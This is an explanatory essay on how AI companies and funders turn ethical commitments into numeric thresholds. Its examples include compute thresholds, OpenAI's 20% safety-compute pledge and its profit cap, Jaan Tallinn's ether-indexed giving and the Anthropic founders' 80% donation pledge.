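# Numeric thresholds as ethical commitments in AI companies and their funders

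## What does it mean to turn an ethical commitment into a number?

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a numeric threshold is a stated quantity that should change what an organisation does once it reaches or misses that quantity. AI companies and their funders use thresholds to express values like caution or generosity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised safety researchers a fixed percentage of its computing power and capped what its early investors could earn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names levels of AI ability at which it will strengthen its safeguards. Legislators have set similar thresholds, usually for the amount of computation used to build a model.

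Most of these commitments concern frontier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the definition from a 2024 summit in Seoul, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A model that counts as frontier this year may therefore not count next year. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous abilities to safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

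Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, and FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed, and specialists mix the two up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds in operations per second, although the figures it lists, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, are totals.

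### Caution as a principle and as a number

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development has reached its "most treacherous stretch" and that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" (Amodei, 2026). Few people would object to this principle, partly because it commits nobody to anything in particular. Two companies could both agree to it, and one could start training its next model tomorrow while the other waited a year.

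The same essay also expresses caution as a number. Amodei reports that Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anyone with access to the company's training records could check the delay. Starting after four weeks would break the commitment, however good the company's reasons.

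But turning the commitment into a number loses part of its meaning. Amodei gave two main purposes for the delay: better security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and better alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Six weeks could pass without progress on either. The length of the delay is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the value they care about. The passage also refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security", which is much closer to that value but has no quantity attached.

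### The six parts of a threshold

A numeric threshold that an outsider could test has six parts: the value it serves, the proxy, the cut-off, the measurer, the consequence, and the procedure for changing it. The European Union's AI Act specifies all six for general-purpose models. The value is public safety, which the Act addresses through the idea of "systemic risk". The proxy is training compute, and the cut-off is 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider measures the compute and must notify the European Commission. According to Koessler and colleagues, the provider of a model above the cut-off must evaluate it, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can amend the cut-off.

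By contrast, Google promised in 2018 that where an AI application carried a material risk of harm, it would proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues count this as a threshold, "albeit a very vague one". The value behind it is clear enough, and so is the consequence that Google would not go ahead if the test were not met. But the promise has no unit for benefit or risk, doesn't define a substantial margin, and depends on what Google itself believes. As a result, a critic who proved that a product did harm might still be unable to prove that Google had broken its promise.

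Each part serves a purpose that the others cannot. Without a stated value, nobody can distinguish honest compliance from gaming (meeting the number while defeating its purpose) or tell when the number is out of date.

The proxy needs a unit and a scope, and a percentage also needs a denominator, the total it is a share of. A hypothetical company might own 100 units of compute today, expect to own 1,000 in three years, and promise 20% to safety. If the denominator is today's stock, the promise amounts to 20 units, which will be 2% of the company's compute by the third year. If the denominator grows with the company, the promise will amount to 200 units by then. Limits with different scopes can't be compared directly. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), and Koessler and colleagues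 describe how the regulators replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total rose only slightly, although comparing 30 with 100 would suggest that the regulators had more than tripled the risk they would accept.

No measurement can settle where the cut-off belongs. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the maximum yearly likelihood that various industries and jurisdictions accept for an accident killing 1,000 people. The limits ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, a hundred-thousand-fold spread on nominally the same question. Some of that spread reflects differences in what the activities are worth to society and what safety costs. Some of it is disagreement about how much risk to tolerate, which a precise figure tends to hide.

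Someone has to measure the model and formally decide whether it has reached the threshold. If a promise doesn't specify who, the company that made the promise does it by default. Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access much like an employee's, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.

A threshold is a commitment only if crossing it has a consequence. That consequence need not be a complete stop. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might hold a veto. The company needs to name the step beforehand so that the promise can be tested.

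The procedure for changing a threshold is the easiest part to forget because it isn't needed when the threshold is announced. Without one, a company can rewrite its threshold shortly before reaching it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it kept its word. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a modest example. The company archives each safety goal there once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it, along with the original wording and target date. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The archive gives 6 October as the completion date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, including new versions of its thresholds for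 automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Public records like these let others see when a company has loosened a threshold, though they don't prevent it from doing so.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have argued about this choice for much longer than AI companies have. A legislature that wants safe roads can order people to drive reasonably, which legal theorists call a standard, or set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which they call a rule. A company's principles-based commitment is a standard, since people judge case by case how it applies, whereas a bright-line rule defines in advance what counts as a breach.

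In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards, so the two require effort at different stages. Someone has to study the road to set a sensible speed limit, but once the sign is up, every driver can read it and a police officer needs only a radar gun to enforce it. A standard such as "drive reasonably" needs no such study, but each driver must work out what it requires on a particular road in particular weather, and a court may have to reconstruct those conditions months later. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires, which also favours rules.

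Suppose a rule takes F more effort to write than a standard but saves d each time somebody applies it. The rule saves effort overall once it has been applied more than F/d times. Drivers consult speed limits millions of times a day, so the effort of studying a road to set its limit is soon recovered. In frontier AI, according to Koessler and colleagues, much of the risk could come from a small number of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. With so few applications, saving effort is a weaker argument for numeric thresholds in AI than on the roads, unless each case-by-case judgement takes a great deal of effort. The case for numeric thresholds in AI therefore has to rest mostly on other grounds.

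Rules are also overinclusive, catching harmless cases, and underinclusive, missing harmful ones. The 50 km/h limit prohibits driving at 55 on an empty road at dawn but allows driving at 48 past a school in fog. A compute threshold has both problems, since a very large model may be harmless and a smaller one dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that better data and new model designs can raise a model's abilities without more compute, so the number of dangerous models a threshold misses can grow over time. Some researchers therefore prefer effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for improvements in algorithms.

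More detail can reduce these errors. A speed limit that varies with weather and vehicle type is still a rule in Kaplow's sense, because its content is fixed before anyone drives, though it takes more work to write and read. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, looks for ways to avoid the problems created both by rules and by their absence. One is to recognise "legitimate rule revision", in which officials and citizens may relax a rule where it is too rigid. A driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital might qualify. Another is to prefer rules that allocate entitlements without dictating outcomes. A promised share of compute is roughly this kind of rule, since it gives a safety team a claim on computing power and leaves open what the team does with it.

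*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to the regulation of frontier AI. It gives as a sample principle that such systems "should be safe and secure", and as a sample rule that developers must test for dangerous abilities by a prescribed protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. The paper treats the choice as a spectrum. British safety regulation has long been in the middle, applying a principle between two numerical rules. In the nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

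For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as knowledge improves, provided that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply the principles. This oversight is needed because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Voluntary commitments often lack it. The company writes the principle, interprets it and judges its own conduct, which makes the argument for starting with principles much weaker.

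### Why organisations choose numbers

One reason to set a numeric limit is self-binding. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has spent heavily on it and a rival may be about to launch something similar. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies then have strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. A limit that the company set before it knew the result makes this motivated reasoning harder.

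Numbers also help outsiders check whether a company has kept its commitment. A company knows far more than its critics about what a precaution would have cost, and if it has only promised to take reasonable precautions, it can use that knowledge to argue that it did. That argument doesn't matter if the company has promised to stay within a numeric limit, although somebody outside the company still has to see the measurement.

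A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals, so it may agree to slow down only if they do, and it needs some way of seeing whether they have. A competitor can match a six-week delay much more easily than an attitude. Amodei describes a looser mechanism called the "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it should work better for practices that are easy to describe and compare. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues report that each could define its thresholds through model abilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Without a common number, it is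 hard for any of the companies to verify that the others are being equally careful.

A number can also make a company's commitment more credible to the public. It sounds like a decision, whereas a principle can sound like public relations, and the company risks embarrassment if it misses the number. But the company gets credit when it announces the number and may not be tested on it until years later.

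### False precision

The main worry is false precision, since a figure can look more exact than the knowledge behind it. To illustrate the risks companies implicitly accept, Koessler and colleagues imagine a company whose new system raises the chance of a malicious actor obtaining a biological weapon by 0.01%. Nobody could currently show that 0.01% was a better estimate than 0.1% or 0.001%. American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour, but aviation regulators have good statistics to work from. Estimates of AI risk rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, because there are few past incidents to learn from. Companies also know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them, so the relevant knowledge is split.

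This uncertainty gives a company room to choose its answer. When a decision depends on an estimate, the company has a reason to want a low one, and the procedure can give the result what Koessler and colleagues call an "added veneer of plausibility". They suggest having separate assessors judge each step towards a biological attack (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), which makes it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate. The uncertainty remains, however, and errors can compound. If each of the five estimates is too low by a factor of three, their product is too low by a factor of 243.

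Compute is easy to count, but that doesn't make it a good measure of danger. Koessler and colleagues describe training compute as a rough proxy for a model's abilities, and those abilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and how well society is prepared. Each step from compute towards risk gives a more relevant quantity that is harder to measure. They therefore recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve scrutiny. They recommend that capability thresholds, which describe a level of dangerous ability, trigger most safeguards, and that companies use risk estimates to help decide where to set those thresholds. Any of these measures can still become less reliable once people aim at it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

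### Four families of threshold

Most numeric commitments of AI companies, their funders and their regulators fall into four families. Capability thresholds are the least obviously numeric, since many are verbal descriptions that a company must turn into test scores before it can apply them. Some do contain a quantity, such as the Anthropic threshold that Zinner (2026) discusses in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. However, there is no agreed unit for measuring that pace.

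| Family | Example | What someone has to measure | Value behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of compute or money | OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the compute it had then secured, over four years, on the control of future AI | Compute that goes to the research, and the total it is a share of | Caution |
| Limits on profit | OpenAI's 2019 ceiling on its first investors' returns, at 100 times their investment | Money paid out to investors | Restraint, and a wider sharing of gains |
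| Compute thresholds | The EU AI Act's line at 10²⁵ FLOP | Arithmetic steps in training | Public safety |
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | The speed of progress with AI's help, against the speed without it | Caution |

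## What became of promises to give safety a fixed share of compute or money?

OpenAI's pledge of computing power is the best documented of the percentage commitments. In July 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and that the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

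Later in the same announcement, they worded the promise slightly differently, saying the compute would come "over the next four years" and go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". They called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It was unclear how much of the compute the new team would get, and when.

### What the team received

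OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The sources were half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

According to these sources, the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

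All of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both, and OpenAI did not respond to him. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The news digest OODA Loop carried a team member's account that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

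The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. That would mean the team suffered mainly from losing a well-connected leader. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have budgeted for its pledge. Despite the promised share, Superalignment had to argue for its compute in every budget round, and the sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to do so successfully.

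In 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that safety work had received less compute than promised. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, summarises the magazine's finding as around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Older chips are slower, so a team with 2% of a company's chips can have less than 2% of its computing power. If each of the team's chips runs at a third of the speed of the others, its share is about 0.7%.

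### Twenty per cent of what?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or just 1% or 2% for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

If OpenAI's stock of chips was one unit in July 2023 and tripled smoothly every year, it would be 3ᵗ units after *t* years. This growth rate is realistic, since OpenAI has put the growth of its compute at about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. One unit running for a year supplies one unit-year of compute, so the total supply over four years would be the area under the growth curve, (3⁴ − 1)/ln 3, or about 73 unit-years. Roughly two-thirds of that would come in the fourth year.

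| What OpenAI might have promised | Compute for safety over four years (unit-years) | Share of all OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything the company uses | 14.6 | 20% |
| 20% of everything it owned or had on order in July 2023, if the orders would triple its stock within a year | 2.2 | 3% |
| 20% of the July 2023 stock, every year | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| 5% of the July 2023 stock, every year | 0.2 | 0.3% |

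The most generous interpretation gives safety 73 times as much compute as the least generous one. OpenAI's wording rules out the most generous, because compute "secured to date" cannot include chips the company had yet to buy or order. It is unclear from the announcement whether the phrase includes chips already on order.

In this model, 20% of the July 2023 stock is 11% of the compute OpenAI uses in the first year. That share falls to 3.7% in the second year, 1.2% in the third and 0.4% in the fourth. The share over all four years depends heavily on the growth rate. It would be 3.7% if the stock only doubled each year and 0.4% if it quadrupled.

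If the *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% refers to all the compute OpenAI was using at the time, the same model gives an estimate of what the team received. OpenAI would have used about 1.4 unit-years during the team's ten months, so the team would have received between 0.014 and 0.027. The least generous interpretation of the promise, 5% of the original stock each year, comes to 0.042 over ten months if OpenAI planned to deliver it evenly. On these assumptions, the team got between a third and two-thirds of the smallest amount OpenAI could have meant.

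But OpenAI never promised to deliver the compute evenly over the four years. It could have given the team very little for three years, made up the difference in the fourth, and still kept its promise by July 2027. Because the promise set no milestones before that deadline, nobody could prove in 2024 that OpenAI had broken it, even as the researchers who were waiting for the compute resigned.

### How OpenAI restated the pledge

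In a U.S. Senate letter dated 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI had promised only 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", so the senators were asking about a much larger promise than it had made.

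OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources "we had secured" over "a multi-year period", and that it was upholding the commitment. It said the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". In its answer on compute, OpenAI gave no figure for what it had allocated so far. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported the reply as a promise of 20% of the company's computing resources, and quoted a post in which Altman similarly described it as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company".

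OpenAI had a point about who would get the compute. In the 2023 announcement, Leike and Sutskever anticipated work by many teams, so a shortfall for Superalignment alone does not prove that the company broke its promise. The announcement gives much less support to the idea that any safety work would count. Leike and Sutskever had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and they described the new team's work as additional to "existing work at OpenAI aimed at improving the safety of current models". Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count compute it was already using to make ChatGPT safer.

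It also became less clear what the 20% was a share of. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, has a copy of an OpenAI safety page that says the company is "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem. Most people would take that to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. OpenAI therefore got credit for a larger promise than the one it had originally made.

### One-third of research budgets

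In October 2023, three months after OpenAI's announcement, a group of researchers including AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a bigger share in a paper. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. In a revised version published in 2024, they estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

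A company would recalculate a share of its budget each year, so the amount would grow with the company. If safety's share of compute matched its share of the budget, one-third of OpenAI's four-year supply in the model above would be 24 unit-years. That is about 30 times what safety would get over the same four years from 20% of the July 2023 stock.

It is hard to decide what to count as safety. A developer might spend 5% of its research budget on alignment research, 10% on detecting misuse, and 20% on training that makes its models both more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. Its safety share would be 5%, 15% or 35%, depending on which of these count as safety. The developer could meet the one-third target by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

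Outsiders have little evidence of how much developers spend on safety. The *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% covers one team at one company, and counting publications instead of money would miss most of the work that companies keep to themselves. Even published percentages would be hard to compare, because there is no agreed definition of safety spending.

### A donor's formula

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the longest-standing funders of AI safety work, instead tied his pledge to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024" to make grants each year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price.

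Tallinn reported giving about twice his minimum in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*. He published figures for later years in the 2021, 2023 and 2024 editions.

| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum ($ million) | Grants ($ million) | Grants as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2 | 4.3 | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | 14.4 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | 23.8 | 44 | 1.8 |
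| 2024 | $2,100.00 | 42 | 51 | 1.2 |

The minimum rose with the price of ether, about twentyfold between 2020 and 2024, so Tallinn's pledge stayed demanding. A fixed promise of $2 million a year would have become trivial. Because the pledge used the year's lowest price, he could meet the minimum by setting aside 20,000 ether in January and selling them on any day that year. The lowest price so far can only fall as the year goes on, so he could also calculate at any point how much would certainly be enough.

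Tallinn also specified that he was counting "endpoint grants", meaning money that reaches the organisations doing the work. His $22 million for 2021 included $1.9 million for organisations that pass grants on to others, and he noted that some of that probably shouldn't count. Excluding all $1.9 million, he still gave $20.1 million, more than the $14.4 million he owed.

This record has limits as evidence. Tallinn set the terms and reported his own results, although the organisations he named as recipients could have contradicted him. He tied the minimum to a number of coins rather than his total wealth, so it is hard to tell from the pledge how large a sacrifice he made. The pledge also ended in 2024. He continued to give, and promised at least $10 million for one 2025 grant round, but when a reader asked whether he had a plan for the rest of his giving, he said he had "no plan".

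### Eighty per cent of a founder's wealth

Anthropic's co-founders have promised a far larger sum. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei announced that all seven had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). He cited inequality as the reason, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026).

The pledge's dollar value has since risen more than fivefold in ten months. In January, Fortune cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each co-founder, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that by October the co-founders together held about $99 billion in stock at the latest private price. After Anthropic's stock market debut in November, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard,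 2026) valued the commitment at $112 billion. The value rose because investors were willing to pay more for the shares, and it could fall if they become willing to pay less.

The founders' pledge is less specific than Tallinn's. Amodei's announcement set no deadline for giving and no yearly minimum. Sataua reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. A company has to be careful about what it tells investors, so the filing is probably a better guide than the announcement to how far the founders have bound themselves.

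It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to the founders' wealth, as Amodei wrote, or to their equity in Anthropic, as Pollard describes it. The two are probably close today, but they could diverge. If a founder whose entire wealth was $20 billion in Anthropic shares sold half of them and invested the proceeds elsewhere, 80% of her wealth would still be $16 billion, but 80% of her remaining Anthropic shares would be $8 billion.

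Anthropic has made separate promises as a company. Pollard reports that it plans to dedicate 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached on its debut. It also matches staff donations of shares, but has reduced the match for new recruits. In 2022 its job advertisements offered three shares for every one an employee gave, on up to half of the employee's equity grant. By 2025 it offered new recruits one for one, on up to a quarter.

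Under the older terms, an employee with 100 shares could give 50 and Anthropic would add 150, making 200 for charity. Under the newer terms, she could give 25 and Anthropic would add 25, making 50. Staff who had joined under the older terms appear to have kept them, which fits the "up to 3-to-1" match described in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). If so, Anthropic became less generous to later recruits without breaking its promise to earlier ones. People outside the company who had expected a large part of its equity to go to charity had no such protection.

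It is too early to judge any of the larger pledges by results. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns part of it, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but set no end date. That would be $2.5 billion a year if spread over ten years, or $1 billion a year over 25 years.

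### Does a minimum become the norm?

American law has set minimum percentages for giving for much longer. Congress first required private foundations to pay out a minimum amount in 1969, and since the early 1980s the minimum has been a flat 5% of their investment assets each year. Grants and the reasonable costs of running the charitable work count towards it. A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay, and owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. It must also publish its figures in its tax return.

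The rule has made it hard for a foundation to keep all its money, but many large foundations with permanent endowments treat 5% as a target and pay out only slightly more. The average payout rate across all foundations is higher, partly because some pass on donations almost as soon as they receive them.

Investment returns help explain this. If a foundation with $100 million earns 5% a year after inflation and pays out 5%, its endowment keeps its value indefinitely, and it gives $25 million over five years. If it pays out 10% a year instead, it gives about $45 million over those five years, but the endowment shrinks to about $77 million. This gives trustees who want their foundation to last forever a reason to stay close to the minimum, though funders who think the next few years will decide how safely AI develops have reason to pay out much more.

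Tallinn exceeded his minimum by between 20% and 100% in the years above, so a minimum need not become the norm. He was not trying to preserve an endowment, and he had chosen a minimum he could easily afford.

An 80% pledge also leaves open how soon the money must reach working charities. If Anthropic's founders put $112 billion of shares into private foundations, the payout rule would require those foundations to pay out about $5.6 billion a year. If they used donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants over time), no federal minimum would apply. Either way, the founders could truthfully say they had donated the money long before most of it reached a working charity. Tallinn ruled this out for himself by counting only endpoint grants toward his own pledge.

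### What the kept promises have in common

Tallinn's pledge and the 5% rule both come due every year, so a shortfall shows up quickly. Both also rest on a total that the giver cannot easily redefine, because anyone can look up the price of ether and tax law defines a foundation's assets. The givers also publish the amounts. OpenAI's pledge had no yearly due date, rested on a total that OpenAI could easily redefine, and came with no published amounts.

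The penalty for missing the target seems to matter less than one might expect, since foundations face a tax while Tallinn risked only embarrassment. But Tallinn is one donor, and he may have chosen a clear formula because he already intended to give. A company less sure of its intentions has good reason to prefer vague terms. If so, clear terms are partly a sign of commitment, and imposing them on a reluctant company would not produce the same results.

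The promises also differed in how hard they were to keep. Tallinn could always meet his minimum by selling 20,000 ether. At OpenAI, the company could not use any chip given to Superalignment for its products, and the researchers had to request chips from managers responsible for both. A smaller pledge might have served the researchers better. If OpenAI had promised 5% of its July 2023 compute each year and published the hours used every quarter, safety would have received only about 0.3% of the company's four-year supply in the model above. But the team could have pointed to a shortfall by the autumn of 2023, while Sutskever was still there to argue on its behalf.

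## Have limits on profit and revenue held?

OpenAI's limit on investors' returns should have been harder to abandon than its compute pledge, because the company wrote the limit into contracts but only stated the pledge on its website. The limit lasted from March 2019 until October 2025. OpenAI removed it while still losing money, so no profit above the limit went to the public.

### How the cap worked

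OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that expected to rely on donations, but within three years its board had decided that donations would never pay for enough computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could offer stakes to investors and employees while the nonprofit's board stayed in control.

Each OpenAI investor agreed in advance to a maximum total return, set as a multiple of their investment. For the first investors, the multiple was 100. If OpenAI made profits, the board could pay some of them out, and only members without a financial stake could vote on those payments. Once investors and employees had received their maximums, the rest belonged to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would have gone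 to the nonprofit.

The cap stood for restraint and for sharing the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". The cap limited the first investors to a hundredfold return, which is rare even for venture capitalists, so they gave up very little unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. If it did, the cap would stop a small group from owning most of the proceeds.

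Later investors accepted much lower multiples. Fortune (2019) noted that Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, Altman put the cap for new investors in "single digits" by 2021.

The amounts became public in May 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft's maximum was $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about seven times its investment. The University of Michigan, which invested $20 million, expected up to $2 billion, or 100 times its investment, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. The nonprofit had its own capped stake in addition to its right to the surplus. It had contributed technology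 valued at $60.8 million and could receive $6.08 billion for it, also 100 times the original value.

### A cap that grew by 20% a year

Press reports in 2023 said that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Evidence at the trial confirmed this for Microsoft. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board described a $92 billion target that would increase with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025, until OpenAI had paid it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said the 20% increases applied to investors generally.

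A 100-fold cap that rises 20% a year would reach about 619-fold after ten increases. The maximum return on a $10 million investment would rise from $1 billion to $6.2 billion. Microsoft's maximum would rise from $92 billion to about $570 billion, or 44 times its investment, even before the adjustment for inflation.

Schizer put the combined targets at $275 billion under the 2023 agreement. A 20% annual increase would add $55 billion in the first year, so OpenAI would have had to pay out that much just to stop the total from growing, and it had no profits to pay out. Schizer pointed out that the increases reduced the surplus reserved for the nonprofit. In 2019 OpenAI had told the public to expect lower multiples in later rounds, and it did negotiate them, but the 20% rule then weakened the limits that investors had already accepted.

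### What replaced the cap

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to pursue a stated mission as well as consider its shareholders. Holders of capped stakes exchanged them for ordinary shares with no maximum return. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to returns above the caps and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%.

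The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. The company promises "significant additional equity" in that case but has not published the number of shares. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) notes that investors therefore cannot work out how much the warrant would dilute their holdings. The public cannot work out what the warrant is worth to the Foundation either.

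A percentage stake can also shrink when a company issues new shares. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion. OpenAI's representatives put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which suggests that new shares had already diluted it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. California Department of Justice (2025) published its agreement in full, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release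 "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

California also gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and can take disputes to a San Francisco court. None of the conditions limits anyone's profit. The attorneys general accepted the loss of a numeric limit on returns and obtained a safety principle, along with named people responsible for applying it.

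### Was it a fair exchange?

OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined because the company did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change to the structure. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, had replied to this argument that a 100-fold cap hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. He was right about the first investors, but a cap of around seven times deters investors more if they hope one huge success will pay for many failures.

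Altman also argued that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong competitors. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* (2025), from the newsletter Obsolete, objects that the caps mattered only if OpenAI did extremely well. If competition kept its profits down, leaving the caps in place would have cost investors little. OpenAI's case for simplicity is better, since stakes with individually negotiated limits are hard to value or trade on a stock exchange. That explains the move to ordinary shares, but not why the Foundation should get 26% of them rather than, say, 40%.

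In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, emphasises that the Foundation's stake will grow as the company does. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, replied in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that it could not judge the exchange without the terms of the caps and the warrant. The trial has since revealed enough about the caps for a rough comparison.

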